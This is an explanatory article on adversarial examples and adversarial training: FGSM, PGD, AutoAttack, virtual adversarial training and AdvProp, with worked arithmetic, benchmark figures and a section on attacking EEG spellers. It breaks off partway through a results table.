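# Using adversarial attacks in training to improve accuracy and robustness

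## How adversarial attacks and adversarial training work

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberately chosen change to a trained model's input that makes the model err. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it, so that it learns from the attacked inputs. The purpose is usually defence, but models trained this way tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In some systems, however, adversarial training has reduced those mistakes too, for reasons that are not obvious. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, reported an early hint of this on handwritten digits. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (Chen, Wang and Wu, 2024) reported it for models that decode brain signals, a field where earlier attempts had mostly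 reduced accuracy.

Given an input x that a classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is a nearby input x + δ on which the model's error is larger, often by enough to change the label. The most common measure of distance is the largest change to any single entry of the input, written ‖δ‖∞. The perturbation size ε is the maximum distance allowed. With ε = 8 on an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, an attack may change every pixel by up to 8 levels. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack. It depends on the attack and on ε, so it is hard to interpret unless both are reported.

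### Finding the worst small change

Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest perturbation δ that would make a model assign an image to a chosen wrong class. This worked but was too slow to use inside a training loop. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

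The derivation is short. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model with weights θ is on input x with true label y. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which one backward pass through the network supplies. For small changes,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ δᵢgᵢ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. Each entry contributes separately, so the best choice is δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. That gives

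x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|.

A linear classifier shows how much damage this can do. Suppose it has 100 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and assigns one class to positive scores and the other to negative scores. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the score also has a standard deviation of 1. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the score by moving each input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. Each move takes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 off the score, so all 100 take off 1.0, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 10). The score falls by a full standard deviation even though each input moves by only a tenth of its own. An example that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and is misclassified.

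Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each input moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. The attack shifts the score ten times as far, and with 10,000 inputs it would shift it a hundred times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this arithmetic that adversarial examples arise because models behave too linearly in high-dimensional spaces, and that extreme nonlinearity in deep networks isn't needed to explain them. For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the size limit. Their logistic regression, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its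 wrong answers.

In a deep network, though, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step in the initial direction may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, in this form:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input x.
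2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every entry by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back: wherever an entry has strayed more than ε from its original value, return it to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM on neural networks, though on a linear model both end at the same point. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had already trained to resist attacks, using CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ε = 8. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

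### Why a failed attack proves little

Those figures also show that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack can lower it and an attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their training method has held up well, but many later defences that looked strong under PGD turned out to be weak.

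Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced false findings of robustness to ordinary PGD's fixed step size, which the tester must guess, and its cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero as the model's probability for the true class approaches 1. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the probabilities round to 0 and 1, so the computed gradient becomes zero and PGD stops moving. This effect is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein found it in a published CIFAR-10 defence. When they divided the defence's outputs by a constant, its decisions stayed the same, but PGD began to work and the apparent robustness fell.

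Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same procedure on a different loss, a ratio of differences between the network's outputs, which rescaling cannot affect;
- the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
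- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per input.

An input counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if the model withstands all four attacks in the suite. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers, and all but two had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein presented the suite as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

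AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) discusses a known weakness of the suite, which is that it tests at one fixed ε, and a single value can make a failed attack look like real robustness. Testing over a range of ε is safer. Papers on brain signals or text often report FGSM or PGD alone, and their robustness figures deserve more caution than their clean accuracy figures, which the choice of attack cannot inflate.

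### Training on the attacks

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the data. Mądry and colleagues put the worst allowed perturbation inside that average:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. For each small batch of data, the training program attacks the current model, computes the loss on the perturbed inputs with their original labels, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. It then discards the perturbed inputs, because the updated model has different weak points. Seven steps of PGD add seven forward and backward passes through the network to every update, so training takes roughly eight times the usual computation.

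FGSM takes much less computation than PGD and can replace it when ε is small and the loss is nearly linear within the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger ε, a network trained with FGSM overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD.

The min-max objective contains no term for clean accuracy, so adversarial training, as Chen and colleagues put it, "does not explicitly optimize the performance on benign examples." Because zero is an allowed perturbation, the worst-case loss can never be smaller than the ordinary loss, and reducing it to zero would reduce the ordinary loss to zero too. Training does not get that far on hard tasks; the hardened CIFAR-10 network, for example, still failed on more than half of the strongly attacked images. While the worst-case loss stays high, training will introduce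 new errors on clean inputs whenever they allow a larger reduction in loss under attack. Mądry and colleagues describe an extreme case in which small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer to every input, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

An attack always moves the linear classifier's score toward the wrong class by ε times the sum of its absolute weights, so under adversarial training a correct score has to be further from zero than that margin, which was 1.0 in the example above. The model can move its scores further from zero, or it can reduce the margin by shrinking the weights on weakly informative inputs, even where those inputs had helped on clean data. It was therefore natural to expect adversarial training to lower clean accuracy, and most researchers who measured this on images found that it did.

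Goodfellow and colleagues had used a gentler objective three years earlier, one that keeps the ordinary loss and adds the adversarial loss to it:

minimise over θ: E[ a · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − a) · L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation and a sets the balance between the two terms. They set a to 0.5, found that it worked and did not tune it further. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used the same mixture but with PGD perturbations and an unweighted sum. They wanted to improve accuracy on clean images and treated the attacked copies as extra training data that might prevent overfitting. The mixed objective penalizes a loss of clean accuracy during training but does not guarantee a gain, and on large image collections the plain mixture had generally done worse than ordinary training.

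### Neural decoders, and what an attack can do to one

A decoder recovers a message from a noisy signal. A neural decoder uses a neural network to do this, whether or not the signal comes from a brain.

EEGNet, a typical brain decoder, takes in a stretch of electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical activity that electrodes pick up at the scalp. In one of the datasets that Chen and colleagues use, volunteers imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue, while 22 electrodes each recorded 1,000 samples over four seconds. The decoder must identify the imagined movement from these 22,000 numbers. EEGNet has only 1,676 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Voltages have no natural scale like the 0 to 255 of pixels, so Chen and colleagues express ε as a fraction of the signal's standard deviation.

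An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to transmitted or stored data so that a decoder can repair errors. In the Hamming code, four message bits travel with three check bits, each of which records whether a particular subset of the message has an even or odd number of ones. If noise flips one of the seven bits, the pattern of failed checks identifies which one, so the decoder needs only a table with eight rows. A code with 64 checks would need a table with 2⁶⁴ rows. Engineers can instead train a network to estimate the most likely error from the failed checks or from the noisy received values. In a quantum computer, the decoder has to rely on the checks, because measuring the stored quantum state directly would destroy it.

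Both kinds of decoder take in many noisy numbers at once, and the linear arithmetic predicts that this makes them vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this vulnerability in brain-controlled spellers, which let people who cannot move or speak type by attention alone. One type, the P300 speller, shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns in random order. The user's EEG shows a small positive wave, the P300, about 250 to 500 milliseconds after a flash of the row or column that holds the wanted character. The decoder identifies the row and column most likely to have produced that wave and picks the character where they cross.

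Zhang and colleagues took training recordings that contained no P300, computed the gradient direction that would make the decoder detect one in each, and summed the directions. They filtered and scaled the sum into a fixed 350-millisecond template, which serves as a fake wave. To type a letter they had chosen, they added the template to the EEG whenever that letter's row or column flashed. The attack can run in real time because the template is made before the user starts typing. Ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks cannot, because they need the whole recording to compute a perturbation.

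With each row and column flashing 15 times, the speller identified one test subject's intended character 91% of the time. Under attack, that fell to 4%, and the speller produced the attacker's chosen character 95% of the time. Gaussian noise of equal energy left accuracy at 92%, as the linear example would suggest. The perturbation had less than a hundredth of the signal's power, and the attacked traces looked almost identical to the originals. The decoder used spatial filters and logistic regression, a classical design that had won a public competition in 2015, so replacing deep networks with simpler methods does not prevent these attacks.

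The attack requires recordings from the particular user. Against the P300 speller, it also requires precise timing and hardly works with a template built from someone else's data. Among eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the attack made the speller nearly useless for four but barely affected one, whose accuracy stayed at 98%. On a second type of speller, which identifies characters by the rate at which they flicker, two of eight subjects resisted the attack. When Zhang and colleagues switched to another decoding method, however, the same templates produced the attacker's character about 90% of the time for both. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, judge that security research on brain-computer interfaces lags well behind what the interfaces can now do.

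### Other uses of the word "adversarial"

Many brain-signal papers that use the term "adversarial" do not involve adversarial attacks. Most of these papers use one of two techniques that have little in common with adversarial training beyond its min-max form.

A generative adversarial network pairs a generator, which produces synthetic data, with a discriminator, which tries to tell the synthetic data from real data, and each improves against the other. EEG researchers use these networks mainly to generate extra recordings when real ones are scarce. If a decoder trained on the enlarged dataset becomes more accurate, the gain comes from the additional plausible data. The method doesn't search for the decoder's weak points, and the synthetic recordings need not be close to any real one.

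Domain-adversarial learning addresses differences in EEG between people or between recording sessions. One part of the network, the feature extractor, turns the EEG into features, and a discriminator predicts from them whose recording it was. The feature extractor is trained to make those predictions wrong, which pushes it towards features that are similar across people. This method leaves the recordings unchanged, whereas adversarial training adds a perturbation δ of at most size ε to them, computed from the gradient of the model being trained. A paper that states no ε and names no attack is probably not about adversarial training.

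## First accuracy gains on handwritten digits and scarce labels

The earliest gains in clean accuracy came on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units on a mixture of ordinary digits and a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples. The network misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the clean test digits. A network of that size usually had an error rate of 1.6% with weight decay, which penalises large weights, or about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They saw the improvement only when they attacked the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the attacked values.

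### Digit classifiers trained on FGSM examples

Because FGSM was much faster, Goodfellow and colleagues could try adversarial training on a stronger model, a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. The network already used dropout to reduce overfitting, so any gain would be in addition to dropout's. They trained it on the mixed objective with a = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, and test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

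That is ten fewer mistakes in 10,000 images, roughly the variation expected by chance in a count of about 90. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, gave better evidence. With ordinary training it overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training its error averaged 0.782% over five runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. The extra units therefore raised the error under ordinary training and lowered it somewhat under adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had also changed the rule for ending training, because the error on clean validation images had levelled off while the error on attacked ones was still falling. The new rule may account for part of the gain. The 0.782% average was statistically indistinguishable from the best earlier figure for networks that ignore the layout of the pixels, 0.79%.

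Adversarial training also cut the network's error on FGSM examples, from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### The worst-case loss in logistic regression

Logistic regression shows exactly what the attack adds to the loss, because FGSM finds the worst perturbation of a linear model. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model assign y = +1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss on one example is then

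ζ(−y(w·x + b)), with ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z)

The function ζ, known as softplus, is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. It always increases, so the attacker should make the score y(w·x + b) as small as possible. By the earlier arithmetic for linear models, the most an attack can take off is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

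ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

(In the published formula a factor y also multiplies ε‖w‖₁, which is correct only for y = +1.)

An ordinary L1 penalty adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, outside the softplus. Both methods discourage large weights, but the L1 penalty does not depend on how well the model classifies the examples, while the effect of the adversarial term shrinks as correct predictions become more confident. When ε‖w‖₁ is 1.0, as in the linear classifier above, the attack raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80 for an example with a correct score of 0.8, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for one with a score of 5. An L1 penalty with λ = ε would add 1.0 in both cases. If the model cannot fit its training data, many scores stay low and the effect of the adversarial term stays large. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse.

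The derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to a single weight wᵢ explains why the method can reduce overfitting. It is the average of

s · (ε · sign(wᵢ) − y·xᵢ), with s = σ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The factor s is largest for the examples that the model fits worst. At the optimum, pixel i can have a nonzero weight only if the s-weighted average of y·xᵢ is at least ε in absolute value. Pixels with a weaker association with the label get a weight of zero. In a small training set, many weak associations are accidents that will not recur in new data, so ignoring them regularises the model and lowers test error. In a large training set, more of the weak associations are real, and ignoring them reduces accuracy.

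*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

The L1 penalty was a poor substitute for adversarial training in the deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the first layer of a maxout network with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε that had worked in adversarial training, and the training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its test error. The researchers argued that the penalty overestimates the damage a perturbation can do, since one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of all ten classes at once.

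### Virtual adversarial training

FGSM needs the true label, which restricts it to labelled data. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed that restriction by looking for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[p‖q] = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. For an input x and current weights θ̂, the virtual adversarial perturbation is

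r* = the r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises KL[p(·|x, θ̂) ‖ p(·|x + r, θ̂)]

Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary length of r, the square root of its summed squares. Training then minimises

loss on labelled data + α · average of KL[p(·|x, θ̂) ‖ p(·|x + r*, θ)]

The average includes both labelled and unlabelled inputs. The prediction at x is a fixed target, and the update changes the weights to move the prediction at x + r* towards it. Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε.

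Doing without the label also avoids a flaw in FGSM. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that a network can learn to recognise the simple pattern FGSM adds and infer the true label from it, which they called label leaking. The digit classifier from 2014 leaked 79 of 10,000 test labels at ε = 0.3, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

A single gradient at x cannot find r*. The divergence is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so its gradient there is zero. Close to x it behaves like a bowl,

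KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The bowl is steepest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, so r* is approximately that eigenvector, scaled to length ε. Computing it directly is too slow for inputs with many dimensions, so Miyato and colleagues used power iteration. It starts from a random unit vector d, multiplies it by H and rescales the result to unit length. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along every eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, and the part with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate.

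The computation never needs H itself. At a tiny displacement ξd, the gradient g of the divergence is approximately ξHd, and one backward pass supplies it. After one iteration,

r* ≈ ε · g/‖g‖₂

One iteration was enough in practice. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reported error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% for one, two and four iterations on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Training took at most about three times the usual computation.

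They illustrated the value of unlabelled data with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the decision boundary cut through clusters of points, where the penalty was high because small movements changed the prediction sharply. Training pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters, so each cluster took on the label of its few labelled members.

On MNIST, the 2015 version cut test error from an ordinary network's 21.98% to 2.33% with only 100 labels, and from 4.32% to 1.25% with 3,000. The ordinary networks were trained only on the labelled digits, while the 2015 version also used more than 55,000 unlabelled ones, so the gains reflect both the extra data and the attack. With 1,000 labels each, the method also roughly halved the error on two other image collections, from 43.21% to 24.63% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and from 20.00% to 9.88% on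 NORB (pictures of 50 objects). EEG researchers later adopted the method.

The gains held up in an independent comparison that tuned each method separately. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) reported that virtual adversarial training lowered error from 20.26% to 13.86% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and from 12.83% to 5.63% on SVHN with 1,000 labels.

These gains depend, though, on unlabelled data from the right classes. *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch* (2024) describes a test on CIFAR-10 in which some unlabelled images belonged to classes absent from the labelled set. Virtual adversarial training reached 76.9% and 75.0% accuracy at two levels of mismatch, against 76.3% for training on the labelled images alone. Newer methods have also outperformed it. *MixMatch* (2019), which uses no attack, combines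 guessed labels for unlabelled images with blends of pairs of images. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, its error was 11.08%, against 36.03% for virtual adversarial training.

### Random noise as a control

If random noise of a suitable size worked as well as adversarial perturbations, there would be no need to search for an adversarial direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks with two kinds of noise, and neither gave much protection against FGSM examples. The network trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of them, and the network trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues also listed noise among the regularisers that had failed to reproduce the benefit of adversarial training, but they published no clean error rates for these networks.

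The test errors below are on clean inputs and come from Miyato and colleagues' 2017 experiments. Their control, random perturbation training, keeps the objective of virtual adversarial training but skips the power iteration, so the perturbation points in a random direction. They tuned its perturbation size, ε, separately, which matters because random noise needs to be larger to have much effect.

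| Data | Ordinary training | Random perturbation | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | – | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

Random noise produced about half of the gain on the two fully labelled sets. The rest came from perturbing inputs in the adversarial direction, which helped most on MNIST with 100 labels. The type of attack also made a difference on fully labelled MNIST, where adversarial training with an FGSM perturbation reached 0.79% error, hardly better than random noise, while an attack that limited the length of the perturbation reached 0.71%.

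One possible reason virtual adversarial training outperforms random perturbations is that random directions make the training updates noisier. To test this, Miyato and colleagues averaged nine random perturbations per update on MNIST, which reduced the noise to about the level of virtual adversarial training early in training. Even with the best α, this control performed worse, so the noise cannot be the whole explanation. They attributed the remaining advantage to the maximum in the objective, which makes virtual adversarial training smooth the model where it is most sensitive, while random noise spreads the smoothing over all directions.

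The perturbations that improved accuracy most were sometimes large enough for a human to notice. In the semi-supervised CIFAR-10 experiments, the perturbation size ε with the best validation accuracy produced images that Miyato and colleagues described as "on the verge of total corruption."

### Larger labelled sets

Adversarial training raised accuracy on handwritten digits but lowered it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on batches in which half the images were adversarial examples. Each attack took one step towards the class that the model considered least likely, with ε drawn at random up to 16 of the 255 pixel levels. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper version of the network.

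They proposed that regularisation might explain both the gains and the loss. A network trained on few labels can fit them almost perfectly, so its main problem is the gap between training and test error, which a regulariser narrows. ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their own training images, and further regularisation could raise those errors by more than it narrowed the gap. This explanation agrees with the logistic formula, in which the adversarial term persists when a model cannot fit its data, but the experiment did not test it directly.

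Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were few, most clearly on MNIST. On the full datasets it reduced clean accuracy, even when each batch included clean images. Yet virtual adversarial training had improved accuracy when all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images were used for training. The two results are compatible because Miyato and colleagues chose ε for its effect on clean accuracy, whereas Tsipras and colleagues trained against attacks of set strengths to study robustness. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) found that training on a larger share of clean images generally raises clean accuracy.

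Unlabelled data can also help. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved for linear regression that adding perturbed examples can increase clean error even when every added label is correct and a perfect predictor exists. They then tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra unlabelled images and a second model trains adversarially on the enlarged set. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

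## Image classification on ImageNet with separate normalisation

Kurakin and colleagues measured accuracy losses below one percentage point on ImageNet, but half of each training batch was clean. Training on attacked images alone reduces accuracy far more. Xie and colleagues cited earlier drops of about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. They saw the same problem in EfficientNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers that range in size from B0 to the larger B7. EfficientNet-B3 classified 81.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly after ordinary training, but only 78.2% after training solely on PGD examples with ε = 4.

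AdvProp (short for "adversarial propagation") turned the accuracy loss from adversarial training into a gain by sending clean and attacked images through separate normalisation layers. Later experiments reproduced the gain but cast doubt on the original explanation.

### The cost of robustness in current models

The best robust image classifiers are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in each of three RobustBench tests, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. The last column averages over all the robust models in each test.

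| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean | Average clean loss against a similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

All three leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network's features after adversarial training. RobustBench lists nothing newer than 2024, so better models may exist outside it. The average accuracy losses are approximate because most of the CIFAR networks had no published accuracy for ordinary training, so Bunzel substituted a related architecture. The ImageNet comparisons all used matching architectures, but some of the ordinary accuracies came from older training recipes, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is. One ImageNet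 model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

Estimates of the loss in clean accuracy vary more for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) put the loss at about 10 points. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) reported a loss of 5.76 points on ImageNet, from 82.64% to 76.88%, for ViT-B16, a transformer with 86 million parameters.

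Methods designed to reduce the loss of clean accuracy have recovered only part of it. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of a robust ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from 64.02% to 65.48% and slightly improved its robustness. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested robust ImageNet classifiers on a sample of 1,000 images at ε = 4. Eleven of them scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack, 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than under 100 steps of PGD.

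Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by scaling up models and synthetic training data, but its fitted curves levelled off below 100%. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that the best network got wrong. Some perturbations within ε = 8 evidently change what a small image appears to show, so training should not be expected to recover the original label.

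### Batch normalisation and mixed data

Xie and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on clean images on a distribution mismatch. They proposed that clean and attacked images produce features with different statistics, and that a batch normalisation layer handles the mixture badly.

Such a layer transforms each feature x into

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. At test time, the layer uses running averages stored during training. The scale γ and the offset β are ordinary learned weights.

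Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within each group and 1 from the distance between each group's mean and the overall mean. A shared normalisation layer therefore subtracts 1 and divides by √2 before it applies γ and β. This gives the clean features a mean of −0.71 and the attacked features a mean of +0.71, both with a variance of 0.5. Two separate layers would give both groups a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

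The difference can affect the next layer, because many networks follow normalisation with a function that sets negative values to zero. If the feature is normally distributed, with γ = 1 and β = 0, half of the clean values are positive after separate normalisation, but only 16% are after shared normalisation. However, γ, β and the later layers can adapt to a constant shift, so this doesn't prove that sharing reduces accuracy.

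Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, offered some evidence that attacks shift these statistics. They attacked trained networks, then replaced the stored averages with the mean and variance of the attacked test batch, without changing any learned weights. Accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.4% to 19.0% on ImageNet. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%, so batch statistics are not better in general. The new statistics also change the network, which would weaken an attack computed for the old ones, so better normalisation may explain only part of the recovery.

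### How AdvProp trains a network

AdvProp gives a network two sets of batch normalisation layers, main ones for clean images and auxiliary ones for attacked images. The idea resembles the alignment of EEG recordings from different people before a decoder learns from them. All other layers are common to both kinds of image. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of clean images with their labels.
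2. Attack the current network through its auxiliary layers. PGD pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class in steps of one pixel level, and ε is between 1 and 4.
3. Pass the clean images through the main layers and the attacked copies through the auxiliary layers. Compute both losses with the original labels and add them.
4. Update the weights. The clean loss alone trains the scales and offsets of the main layers, the adversarial loss alone trains those of the auxiliary layers, and the sum trains everything else.

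After training, the developer deletes the auxiliary layers, so the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one. Every test image goes through the main layers. During training, the auxiliary layers add only about 0.5% to the parameters of EfficientNet-B7.

The objective is the unweighted sum of clean and adversarial losses described earlier. AdvProp adds separate normalisation for clean and attacked images, which lets the shared weights learn from both.

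### Accuracy gains on clean and distorted images

Xie and colleagues first tried a simpler way to keep clean and attacked images apart. They trained on attacked images for 175 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fine-tuned on clean ones. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8% accuracy, 0.3 points above ordinary training, but B3 scored 0.2 points below it. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning had overwritten some of what the networks learned from the attacked images.

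AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%, and that of the larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%. The B8 result was the best on ImageNet at the time for a model without extra training data. It also beat a network with 9.4 times as many parameters that had been trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Larger networks benefited more, with gains of at least 0.6 percentage points for EfficientNets above B4 and at most 0.4 for those below it.

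ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 0.16 points. Chance is unlikely to explain gains of 0.7 points, but it could explain B3's gain of 0.2. The small gains may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried several attack strengths and reported the best result for each network on the same validation images.

Improvements were larger on images that differ from the training data, as the results for B7 show:

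- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. B7's mean corruption error, a score on which lower is better, fell from 59.4% to 52.9%.
- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs selected because classifiers find them hard. Accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.
- Stylized-ImageNet removes an image's local texture but keeps its overall shapes. Accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.6%.

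Even B3, which hardly improved on ordinary images, cut its corruption error by 5.1 points and gained 3.6 points on the stylised set. Xie and colleagues concluded that training with attacks makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape.

AdvProp also compared well with AutoAugment, a set of automatically selected image transformations such as rotation and shearing. On B7 with basic preprocessing, AutoAugment raised accuracy by 0.5 points, AdvProp by 0.9 and the two together by 1.2. On the smaller B0, AutoAugment was slightly better. AdvProp's advantage in large networks fits the idea that attacked images work as a regulariser, because large networks have more capacity to overfit.

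### Attack strength and the auxiliary layers

Small networks did best with weak attacks. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.6% with ε = 1 but only 77.1% with ε = 4, just below the 77.3% from ordinary training. B7 improved from 85.0% at ε = 1 to 85.2% at ε = 4 and 85.3% at ε = 6. The exact form of the attack mattered less. B7 still reached 85.3% without PGD's projection step, which keeps perturbations within ε.

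Networks trained on the same mixture of clean and attacked images, but with a single set of normalisation layers, served as a baseline for measuring what the auxiliary layers contributed. The clean accuracies below are for ε = 4.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixture, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
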